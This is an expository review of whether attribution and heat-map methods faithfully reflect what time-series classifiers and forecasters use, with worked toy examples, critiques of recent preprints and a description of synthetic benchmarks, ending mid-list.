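# Do attribution methods for time-series models show what the model uses? The evidence and the tests

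## What attribution methods compute and what it means for them to be faithful

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as a patient's heart rate each minute or a shop's daily sales. A time-series classifier assigns the whole series to a class, such as normal or abnormal heartbeat. A forecaster predicts the values that will follow. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi et al., 2023) surveys the neural networks now used for both tasks: convolutional, recurrent and graph networks, and transformers. These networks have so many parameters that nobody can tell by reading them why a particular series led to a particular prediction.

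An attribution method takes a trained model and one input series and gives each time step a score that is meant to measure how much that step influenced the prediction. Software then colours the plotted series by score to make a heat map. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) presents such maps for two classifiers on GunPoint, a public dataset of hand movements. For one recording of an actor drawing a gun, the first classifier's map put most weight on the absence of a dip when the actor lowers the arm, while the second's put most weight on the draw itself. If the maps are right, the two classifiers rely on different parts of the same recording, but the maps alone are not enough to establish that they are right.

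Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, give the usual formal set-up for classifiers. The input x is a table of T time steps and D channels, where a channel is one measured variable such as heart rate. The classifier turns x into class probabilities. The attribution is a table of the same shape that scores each channel at each time step for its influence on the probability of the predicted class. A signed attribution is positive where a value raised that probability and negative where it lowered it, while an unsigned attribution gives only the size of the influence. Forecasters have more outputs to explain. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes a forecaster as mapping T steps of D channels to W future steps of the same channels. A model that makes hourly forecasts of seven channels for 24 hours therefore has 168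 outputs, and each could have its own attribution table.

### How the main families compute a score

In the formulas below, f is the single model output being explained, x is the input series and xₜ is its value at step t. Several methods also need a reference input r, a series that represents "no information" and is often all zeros.

The gradient method scores step t by the partial derivative ∂f/∂xₜ at x, the rate at which the output would change if xₜ moved by a tiny amount. This takes little compute, but it can give no credit to an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) demonstrates this with the one-input function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero and the input gets no credit. A common variant multiplies the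 gradient by the input value, which also gives zero here.

Integrated gradients, which the same three researchers proposed as a remedy, accumulates gradients along the straight line from r to x:

IGₜ = (xₜ − rₜ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xₜ dα

In practice, 20 to 300 calls to the model are enough to approximate the integral. The scores add up to f(x) − f(r), a property called completeness. A related group of methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output backwards through the network layer by layer under fixed rules. Sundararajan and colleagues object that these methods can give different attributions to two networks that produce the same output for every input.

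Occlusion needs no gradients. It replaces one time step (or a short window) with another value and uses the drop in the output as the score: f(x) − f(x with xₜ replaced).

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint cost among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on them to create SHAP, which assigns each feature an importance value for one particular prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the procedure. Put the steps in a random order, start from the reference input, switch the steps one by one to their actual values, and note how much each switch changes the output. The Shapley value of a step is its average change over all orders. Written out for n steps, with v(S) for the output when only the steps in the set S have their actual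 values:

φₜ = Σ over all S without t of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {t}) − v(S) ]

These scores are complete too. Because n steps have n! possible orders, software either samples the orders or uses fewer, larger units. Mujkanovic and colleagues cut the series into slices of nearly equal length and give each slice one score, which assumes that neighbouring points affect the model in a similar way.

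Learned-mask methods explain a prediction by optimising a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each part of the input, where 1 keeps the part and 0 overwrites it. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) describes two ways to do this for images. The deletion game finds the smallest region whose removal makes the score of the target class collapse, and the preservation game finds the smallest region that is enough to keep the score high. The preservation game minimises λ‖m‖₁ − f(Φ(x; m)), where f is the target class score, Φ(x; m) is the partly overwritten input, ‖m‖₁ is the total amount kept and λ sets how heavily that amount is penalised. According to *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023), later researchers applied the preservation game to time series, overwriting parts of the input with a blur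 along the time axis.

The attention layers in transformers also compute a weight for every pair of positions in the series. Some researchers treat large weights as attributions, but others dispute this.

### One function, four heat maps

Suppose a model computes f(x) = 2·x₁ + max(x₃, x₄). Its output is 2 + 4 = 6 for the input (1, 5, 4, 3) and 0 for a reference input of zeros. The formula shows which inputs the model uses and how it uses them.

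| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Step 1 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Step 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Step 3 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Step 3 |

At this input x₃ is larger than x₄, so a small change in x₃ changes the maximum by the same amount, and a small change in x₄ has no effect. This gives the gradient row. Occlusion gives the same numbers because setting x₃ to zero makes x₄ = 3 the maximum and lowers the output by only 1, while setting x₄ to zero changes nothing. Integrated gradients scales the whole series up from zero, and x₃ stays larger than x₄ all the way, so step 3 is credited with all 4 units. Shapley values average each step's contribution over the orders in which the steps can be added. In half of the orders, step 3 comes before step 4 and adds 4, after which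 step 4 adds nothing. In the other half, step 4 comes first and adds 3, and step 3 adds the remaining 1. The averages are 2.5 for step 3 and 1.5 for step 4.

Each row is calculated correctly, but the methods disagree about which time step is most important. Two of them pick step 1 and the other two pick step 3, and step 4 is either irrelevant or nearly as important as step 1, depending on the method. Learned masks also disagree, since a mask that may overwrite only one step with zero (the deletion game) selects step 1, while a mask that may keep only one step (the preservation game) selects step 3. All the methods assign zero to step 2, even though its value of 5 is the largest in the series, because the function never uses it.

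The four methods agree on step 1 partly because the function is linear in x₁ and x₁ happens to be 1. With x₁ = 3, the gradient would still be 2 but the other three methods would give 6, because the gradient is a rate of change per unit of input, while the other methods give amounts of output.

Sundararajan and colleagues published a similar example. For min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and a zero reference, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, and Shapley values split it evenly between x₁ and x₂. They consider it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

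Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain such disagreements by proving that eight popular methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and a sampled version of SHAP, all fit a linear function to the model near the input. The methods differ in the region they fit over and in how they measure error. The gradient method uses points vanishingly close to the input, integrated gradients uses copies of the input shrunk by a random factor, and SHAP uses random subsets of features. By their "no free lunch" theorem, for any explanation that is accurate over one region, there is another region where its error is at least the distance between the model and the nearest linear function. If the model is itself linear, that distance is zero and one explanation can be accurate everywhere. In the example, the rows of the table differ on the maximum,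 which is the nonlinear part of the model.

### The core assumption and what it leaves open

People who use heat maps assume that time steps with high-magnitude attributions significantly influence the prediction. Whether this is true depends on what "influence" means, and it can mean several things. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 existing methods can each be described by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise the influence.

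One open question is whether the size of a score matters or only its rank. Correct ranks are enough to pick out the three highest-scoring minutes of a recording, but saying that one minute contributed twice as much as another requires correct sizes. Raw gradients are poorly suited to either purpose when channels have different units, since converting a temperature channel from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides its gradient by 1.8. Sundararajan and Najmi list independence from units among the properties that an attribution should have.

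The result also depends on whether steps are removed one at a time or together. In the example, overwriting step 3 with zero lowers the output by 1 and overwriting step 4 leaves it unchanged, but overwriting both lowers it by 4. Step 1 is therefore the most damaging single deletion, while steps 3 and 4 are the most damaging pair. Jang and colleagues point out that joint removal can also hide influence, because when some steps raise the output and others lower it, their effects cancel and the output may barely move even though every step mattered.

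The replacement value can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose that, for the same model and input, occlusion replaces a step's value with the series average, 3.25, instead of zero. Step 1 then gets −4.5, because raising its value from 1 to the average raises the output, while step 3 gets 0.75.

A more sophisticated option is to average over the values that the missing steps could plausibly take, given the remaining steps. Covert and colleagues argue that this conditional approach is the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Sundararajan and Najmi show that it can give credit to variables the model does not use. Their example model computes y² and ignores x, but x and y are large together in the data. For the input x = 5, y = 5, conditional Shapley values give both variables the same score, 11.25. They also trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes.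 The model did not use seven of the ten variables, but the conditional method still gave those seven non-zero scores.

The two positions concern different questions. Conditional averaging measures how much information a value gives about the output. When the values in a series depend on each other, a step that the model ignores can still give a lot of information about the output, and so receive a high score. That score is misleading for someone who wants to know whether the model uses the step.

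The user also chooses which output to explain. *PAX-TS* (2025), a method for explaining forecasters, scores each input step by its relation to a chosen property of the forecast. In one example, the property was the forecast's maximum, which had a positive relation to the first 19 input steps and a negative relation to the last. Choosing another property could have produced a different map.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. The paper proves that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. It recommends stating a concrete question first. Running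 the model repeatedly on changed inputs can then answer it better than many elaborate attribution methods.

The converse of the core assumption, that low scores mark unimportant time steps, needs its own evidence. An engineer who removes a sensor because it has low scores is relying on this converse. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) state both assumptions in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*: changing important steps should alter the prediction significantly, and changing irrelevant ones should have minimal impact. Step 4 in the example shows how the second assumption can fail. Three of the four methods give it a score of zero. But once step 3 has been deleted, deleting step 4 lowers the output by another 3 units, half of the original output, and raising x₄ from 3 to 6 with everything else in place raises the output by 2.

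### Faithfulness

Whether a heat map is accurate depends on which changes to the input it should predict and how closely. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its definition of faithfulness, which also applies to time-series models. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if its scores predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within ξ. That is, |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ is the change the scores imply. The paper also requires the interventions to be valid, meaning that training must have prepared the model for the changed inputs. Otherwise the model extrapolates, and the measured effect may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary data.

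For the four-step function, if the family consists of shifts each below 0.5, the gradient predicts every change exactly because x₃ stays larger than x₄. If the family consists of setting one step to zero, occlusion is exact by construction, while Shapley values miss by up to 1.5 and integrated gradients by up to 3. If the family includes setting any group of steps to zero, and the prediction is the sum of their scores, occlusion misses by 3 when steps 3 and 4 are both set to zero, since it predicts a loss of 1 and the true loss is 4. Integrated gradients also miss by up to 3, and Shapley values by up to 1.5.

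No heat map is exact for that last family, because the scores for steps 3 and 4 would have to be 1 and 0 but add up to 4. The best compromise is 2 and 1, which misses all three requirements by 1. Some error of this kind is unavoidable whenever steps interact, so the useful question is how large it is.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reach the same view from a review of explanations for language-processing models. They observe that heat maps rest on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find inputs where it doesn't match the model. They consider it unproductive to keep proving that methods are not strictly faithful, and they call for measures of how faithful a method is, which could show when it is faithful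 enough for a given task or region of inputs.

A single map also doesn't show how far from the input it applies. The gradient in the example holds only until x₄ overtakes x₃, and we can't tell from the four scores where that happens. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows more generally that one explanation at one input gives no tangible information about a complex decision function without some further assurance, such as that the function is simple or that the explanation stays stable nearby.

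Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but false account of the model's reasoning. Checking whether users make better decisions with an explanation does not test its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had no connection to the model's reasoning. They therefore argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could judge its faithfulness would already understand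 the model.

A faithful attribution shows what the model uses, not what causes outcomes in the world. If a hospital model relies on how often nurses take a measurement, a faithful attribution will highlight those measurements, but that doesn't mean measuring patients less often would make them healthier. The term can be confusing because researchers in causal inference use "faithfulness" for an assumption about how statistical independence in data relates to causal structure.

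### Why time series are harder than images

Researchers developed many attribution methods on images, and several features of time series make these methods awkward to apply. The most important is autocorrelation, the statistical dependence between values at different times. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2025) lists autocorrelation, seasonality and regime shifts among the properties that can make standard explanations of economic forecasters unreliable.

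In an autocorrelated series, yesterday's value can be correlated with the forecast even if the forecaster uses only today's value, because yesterday's value affects today's. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* argues that existing methods confuse this mediated influence with direct influence. It proposes a stricter standard of faithfulness, under which an explanation must recover the time steps the forecast directly depends on. On this view, tests based only on the model's output are necessary but not sufficient.

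The other difficulty is that neighbouring values are so strongly dependent that changing one while holding the next fixed produces series unlike the real data, as *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) notes. For example, the changed series might show a room thermometer reading 20, 20, 0 and 20 degrees in successive minutes. The model's response to such an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data, may be arbitrary.

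Neighbouring steps are also redundant. If the example input is instead (1, 5, 4, 4), steps 3 and 4 have the same value, and occlusion gives both a score of zero because the output stays the same when only one of them is occluded. Yet together they supply 4 of the 6 units of output. A densely sampled heartbeat contains many such near-duplicates. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. (Completeness in that paper is a property of the ranking and is unrelated to the sum of the scores.) The proof assumes only that equally good models can rely on such features differently. Two forecasting models with the same accuracy may therefore use different steps from a group of adjacent ones, and a ranking that is right for one model can be wrong for the other.

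Time series have no obvious equivalent of the black picture that conventionally serves as a blank for images. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that most models cannot accept a series with a piece missing or filled with null values, so the gap must be filled with other values. They consider zeros, two kinds of average and two kinds of random noise, and concede that none of the five removes all information. Zeros can create sharp jumps at the edges of the gap. Their meaning also depends on the data, since zero is the average value in a standardised series but indicates a stopped heart in a raw heart-rate recording. Baer et al. (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, add that a classifier may have learned to associate zero with one of its classes, in which case overwriting an important step with zero could strengthen the prediction.

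Integrated gradients has the same problem because of its reference input. With a zero reference, every point on its path is a scaled-down copy of the original series. Jang and colleagues object that the model's training data may not have included such series. They also object that scaling preserves the relations between past and present values along the whole path, so the method doesn't measure the effect of breaking them. This is why integrated gradients gives zero to step 4 in the example, where scaling the series down never makes x₄ larger than x₃.

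A classifier can base its decision on features that don't belong to any particular time step, such as the frequencies in a signal or the mean and spread of the whole series. Scores over time slices fail to capture these features, so Mujkanovic and colleagues built separate explanations for them.

Finally, attribution maps for time series are hard to check by eye. When a heat map for a photograph highlights the background instead of the dog, a viewer notices at once, even without knowing whether the map or the model is at fault. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) points out that time series come from many sensors and processes and often lack the patches or textures that people use to find what matters in an image. Even a domain expert cannot easily judge either whether a map reflects the network's reasoning or whether it marks the features that really separate the classes.

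## Small models in which the right answer can be worked out

Nobody knows in advance what a correct heat map for a large network looks like. But anyone can read off which inputs a model uses if it fits on one line, like the max-function example above. If they also know the rule that generates the data, they can work out what difference each input makes on real data. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a preprint from July 2026, uses three such models to argue that standard attribution methods fail on time series. Each model forecasts the next value of a series from the last two, x₁ and x₂.

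### Three forecasters with two inputs

In the preprint's first setting, each value depends partly on the one before it: x₂ = δx₁ + ε, where δ is a non-zero constant and ε is random noise independent of x₁. The two models are

f₁ = βx₂

f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁

with β and γ both non-zero. The first model ignores x₁ and the second uses it. Because the two values are correlated, x₁ helps to predict the output of f₁, but only through x₂. An attribution method that measures what the model uses should therefore give x₁ a score of zero under f₁ and some other score under f₂.

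The second setting has no noise, so x₂ = δx₁ exactly. The preprint compares f₁ with

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

The bracket is zero for every series this process can generate, so f₁ and f₃ make the same forecast for all of them, but they are different functions. Multiplying out gives f₃ = (β + γ)x₂ − γδx₁, whose derivative with respect to x₁ is −γδ at every input. With β = 1 and γ = δ = 0.5, both models forecast 1 for the series (2, 1). If x₁ rises to 3 while x₂ stays at 1, f₁ still forecasts 1 but f₃ forecasts 0.75.

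The preprint reports these overall scores for x₁:

| Method | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency (size of the gradient) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

KernelSHAP is a sampling version of SHAP, TimeSHAP and ShapTime adapt SHAP to sequences, and TS-MULE is another method that perturbs the input.

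Most of the table can be checked by hand. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) covers the marginal version of SHAP, which fills in missing inputs without regard to the known ones. In a linear model, this version gives each input a SHAP value equal to its coefficient times the difference between the input's value and its mean. The coefficient of x₁ is 0 in f₁, γ in f₂ and −γδ in f₃. If γ = δ = 0.5 and x₁ follows a standard normal distribution, whose average distance from the mean is about 0.80, the average sizes of the SHAP values are 0, 0.40 and 0.20. The gradients have sizes 0, 0.50 and 0.25. These values match the last two rows exactly and the KernelSHAP row closely. The methods in those rows made no calculation errors, so whether their f₃ scores are wrong depends only on what the right answer is.

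ShapTime gives a score of 1.27 to a value that f₁ never uses. The preprint explains this by autocorrelation in the data, but KernelSHAP returned zero on the same data, so autocorrelation cannot be the whole cause. TS-MULE's score of 0.01, by contrast, counts as a failure only because the preprint treats any non-zero score as meaning that the value influences the output. With a threshold of 0.05, TS-MULE would have been correct for both f₁ and f₂.

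### DAG-faithfulness

The preprint counts every non-zero score under f₃ as an error because its criterion is DAG-faithfulness. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of arrows that never loop back. The preprint draws an arrow from an input to the forecast if the input adds information about the forecast once all the other inputs are known. A second diagram has arrows from the inputs that the attribution method scores above a threshold. The explanation is DAG-faithful if the two diagrams imply the same conditional independences. The criterion therefore ignores how much each input matters.

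The preprint reduces this to two conditions:

- On-manifold evaluation: two models that agree on every input the data can produce must receive the same scores. (The "manifold" is the set of such inputs.)
- Conditional separation: an input must score zero if it adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known.

For f₁ and f₂, conditional separation gives the same result as the formulas. For f₃, it requires x₁ to score zero, because x₂ alone determines the forecast on real data. On-manifold evaluation also requires x₁ to score zero for f₃, given that x₁ scores zero under f₁.

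However, the argument that removes x₁ also removes x₂. When x₂ = δx₁, x₁ determines x₂, so x₂ adds no information about βx₂ once x₁ is known. By the preprint's definition, neither input has an arrow to the forecast, even though f₁ depends only on x₂ and its output varies from series to series. The preprint nevertheless draws an arrow from x₂ in this setting.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, explain where the definition fails by separating several meanings of "irrelevant". An input is functionally irrelevant if the function never changes with it, and conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information given the other inputs. They prove that the two meanings coincide for an output without noise, provided that the function is regular enough and that the input still varies when the others are held fixed. In the first setting, the noise ε guarantees this variation, so f₁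 and f₂ have an undisputed answer. Without ε, each input is redundant given the other, so an input can be conditionally irrelevant even though the function changes with it.

The criterion's result also changes abruptly when a little noise is added. Suppose x₂ = δx₁ + ε, where the noise ε has a typical size of 0.001. Then f₃ equals βx₂ + γε. Computing ε requires both x₁ and x₂, so both inputs get an arrow, even though with γ = 0.5 the extra term moves the forecast by only about 0.0005. Without the noise, neither input gets an arrow. Real measurements nearly always contain some noise, so in practice the criterion would usually keep the arrow that the preprint calls spurious.

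Another weakness is that the two conditions only forbid credit, so a method that gave zero to every input of every model would satisfy both. FIT and WinIT, which fill gaps with generated values, come close to this in the preprint's own tests, scoring x₁ at 0.00 under all three models, including f₂.

### Which claims the preprint proves

The appendix of the preprint contains a proof about one score, the average absolute value of E[f | x₁] − E[f], which is how far the expected output moves when x₁ is the only known input. The score is |βδ|·M under f₁ and |βδ + γ|·M under f₂, where M is the average distance of x₁ from its mean. If γ = −2βδ, the two scores are equal, and no threshold can separate a model that ignores x₁ from one that uses it. The algebra is correct, but the result depends on discarding the sign. With β = 1, δ = 0.5, γ = −1 and a mean of zero, knowing x₁ moves the expected output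 to 0.5x₁ under f₁ and to −0.5x₁ under f₂, so a signed score would tell the models apart.

The preprint extends this result to SHAP and TimeSHAP on the ground that their scores are at least a fixed positive multiple of the score in the proof. Its table contradicts that, because KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP give 0.00 under f₁, where the score in the proof is positive.

Under f₁, only the conditional version of SHAP credits x₁, contrary to a separate theorem that the marginal version does too. If x₁ has mean zero, learning x₁ first moves the expected output from 0 to βδx₁, and learning it after x₂ changes nothing, so the conditional version gives x₁ the average over the two orders, βδx₁/2. The marginal version gives it exactly zero.

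The claims about f₃ are better supported. The derivative −γδ is exact, and a single counterexample shows that gradient methods can break the on-manifold condition. But f₃ conflicts with other parts of the preprint. According to one remark, a non-zero average gradient guarantees an arrow, yet f₃ has a non-zero gradient everywhere and no arrow from x₁. The preprint also proposes testing explanations on real data by changing an input that has no arrow, holding the others fixed and checking that the forecast stays the same. Under f₃ the forecast would move by −γδ for each unit of x₁, so an explanation that met the criterion would fail the test. This happens because the test measures what the function computes, while the criterion concerns what it does on real data.

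### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers had argued over the same conflict in SHAP for years. Chen and colleagues describe it as a choice between being "true to the model" and being "true to the data". The first approach changes inputs freely, even if that takes them off-distribution. The second considers only inputs that the data could produce.

Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes model showed that conditional Shapley values can credit an input that the model ignores, whereas marginal ones give it no credit. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the marginal answer is right because the inputs to a program cause its output, regardless of how the real-world quantities they represent are related. A user can feed the program any combination of values.

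Such combinations also occur by accident, for example when a sensor drops out for one reading and x₁ arrives as zero while x₂ is correct. This shifts the forecast of f₃ by γδx₁ but does not change the forecast of f₁. An operator choosing between the two models would want to know about this difference, and only a score that is true to the model shows it.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) objects that marginal methods combine values from different data points, which is justified only if the features are independent. In time series they rarely are. *DynSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining predictions of patient survival, tests for dependence over time in two medical datasets by checking whether a measurement at one visit helps to predict the same measurement at the next. It finds such dependence and concludes that marginal SHAP is unsuitable for time series. The dependence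 shows that marginal SHAP will query the model on unrealistic series, but not that the resulting scores misdescribe the function.

A model's behavior on unrealistic inputs can dominate an attribution score. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of an image classifier that tends to predict "dog" whenever many random pixels are black. If a method explains a photograph of a dog by blacking out pixels, its scores will partly reflect this quirk, even though the quirk never affects ordinary photographs.

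A dishonest developer could use this freedom to hide a model's reliance on x₂. Setting γ = −β turns f₃ into βδx₁, which uses only x₁ but gives the same forecasts on real data as f₁, which uses only x₂. Replacing f₁ with βδx₁ would reduce the marginal score of x₂ to zero without changing those forecasts. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes earlier work that hid this kind of reliance in models that depended entirely on a sensitive attribute such as race. The researchers changed the models' behaviour only on inputs outside the data, and the Shapley values then showed no contribution from the attribute.

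The same thing can happen without any intent to deceive. Every value of γ fits the noiseless data equally well, so training cannot determine it, and two training runs could end with different values and different scores for x₁. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models. The averages are stable and show interchangeable inputs as tied. But they describe what the training procedure tends to produce, and a hospital that runs one of these models may need to know which input that model uses.

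Chen and colleagues ran an experiment for each side. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on a large set of peer-to-peer loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced as many as ten of them, in ranked order, with their average values. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. In the second, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of those genes plus noise. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one did.

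Neither experiment settles the dispute, because each used a measure of success that favours one side. In a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal ranking was bound to do well in the loan experiment. In the gene experiment, methods scored well for finding the true causes of the response, including genes that the fitted model did not use.

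As a compromise, Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that behaviour on unlikely inputs counts for little. Taufiq and colleagues point out that this explains the product instead of the model. In their counterexample, the model is exp(x₁²/2) and the two inputs are independent standard normals. The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model's output exactly, so x₁ gets a score of zero even though it is the only input the model uses.

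Their own proposal is to set inputs freely but average only over the results in a region close to the data. This removes the black-pixel problem but doesn't resolve the two-input case. Suppose the region is a narrow band around the line x₂ = δx₁. Fixing x₁ then forces x₂ to be close to δx₁, and the method gives x₁ about half of the credit under f₁, even though f₁ doesn't use x₁. When the data lie almost on a line, neither input can vary enough on its own while staying close to the data.

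An example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the data-based view has more than one answer. A model must recover a signal y from two inputs. One is x₁ = y − x₂, which could be a sensor reading pulled down by a drift x₂. The other is the drift itself, which is independent of y. The best linear model is x₁ + x₂, which equals y exactly. Changing x₂ alone changes the output by the same amount, so the function uses x₂. Because the output is y, x₂ alone gives no information about it, but x₁ and x₂ together determine it completely. A test for simple association would therefore find no link between x₂ and the output, while DAG-faithfulness would require an arrow between them.

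Gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model near the input) all give credit to variables like x₂. This credit correctly reflects what the model uses, because the model could not recover y without x₂. Haufe and colleagues still consider it a serious flaw, since people read a high score as a sign that the variable is related to the outcome. A doctor might take the drift for a symptom. Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should first define the problem an explanation is meant to solve and then judge whether the explanation is correct for that problem.

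### An impossibility theorem for nonlinear models

The models f₁, f₂ and f₃ are all linear, so their problems come entirely from the dependence between inputs. Nonlinear models have a separate problem that remains even when the inputs are independent. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, mentioned earlier, addresses this problem and shows that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing.

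In the theorem's set-up, a user sees the score of one input and must decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the current input, for example that the output rises or falls as that input increases. The user's decision rule has a success rate for each description, measured on the model that fits the description and on which the rule does worst. A coin toss achieves 50% on both, and always giving the same answer achieves 100% on one and 0% on the other, so the two rates add up to 100% for a user who guesses. According to the theorem, no rule can achieve a higher total if the attribution method is complete and linear.

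Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem requires a class of models, such as neural networks, rich enough to match any of the behaviours in question near the input and vary freely elsewhere. The reference value must also lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If the method averages over several reference values, some of them must lie outside it.

Two models with a single input show why the theorem holds. Let the reference be 0 and the current input 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises with slope 2 until x = 0.75, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls with slope −2, reaching 1 at x = 1. Any method that satisfies completeness gives the input a score of 1 for both models, since f(1) − f(0) = 1. But a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version: for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model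 in the class has both. A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that raising a value raises the output, and a zero score doesn't guarantee that the model ignores it.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might seldom resemble model B. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the simple family axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, at the input x = 1. For a range of reference distributions, every complete and linear method gets the direction of the effect wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none of them time series, and used attributions to predict which way the output would move and whether it was sensitive to a feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but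 no method clearly beat guessing on images.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models or to the gradient, which is not complete and always gives the right answer for small enough input changes in a smooth model. A user can also skip attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries are enough to detect whether changes of up to 5% in some features can move the output by more than 1%, if the output never changes faster than the input. For ten features changed together, about 20,000 random queries detect this more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single feature, their formula gives a detection rate of 92% after five queries, since 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92.

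The number of model calls needed therefore depends on how specific the question is. Checking whether a forecast responds to one particular hour's reading takes a few calls, but checking every joint change to a week of hourly readings is infeasible because the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of values. Direct queries also don't settle the dispute over f₃, because the user still has to decide whether x₂ should stay fixed or change with x₁.

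Theory can show that no score is faithful to every question, because f₁ and f₃ need equal scores for one purpose and different scores for another. Finding out how often the scores mislead people who use trained time-series models requires measurements on real models. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that rankings of strongly correlated features must sometimes change when a model is retrained, but it took a survey to find that this instability affected 68% of 77 public datasets. The survey covered overall rankings of features, so it gives no error rate for heat maps of individual series.

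## Synthetic series with a signal planted at a known place

Unlike the two-input forecasters above, trained networks have no readable formula, but researchers can control the training data. They generate series of random noise, add a pattern at a place they choose and make the class depend on that pattern alone. A network that classifies new series correctly must be using the pattern, so its attribution maps should highlight the pattern's location.

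*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) used this design for the first systematic benchmark of attribution methods on multichannel series. Each series has 50 channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. The background comes from one of seven random processes, including independent Gaussian noise, noisy sine waves and an autoregressive process in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise. The researchers then add 1 to every cell in the planted region for series in the positive class and subtract 1 for series in the negative class.

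Ten designs vary the region of shifted cells. In the "middle box" design, the region is a central rectangle that covers more than 35% of the cells, or less than 10% in a small version. In "moving box", the rectangle moves from one series to the next. "Rare time" puts the signal in most channels for a few steps, and "rare feature" puts it in a few channels for most steps. Two other designs encode the class in the position of the shifted cells instead of the direction of the shift. Combining the ten designs with seven processes gives 70 datasets.

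The researchers trained four kinds of network:

- an LSTM, which reads the series one step at a time and carries a memory forward;
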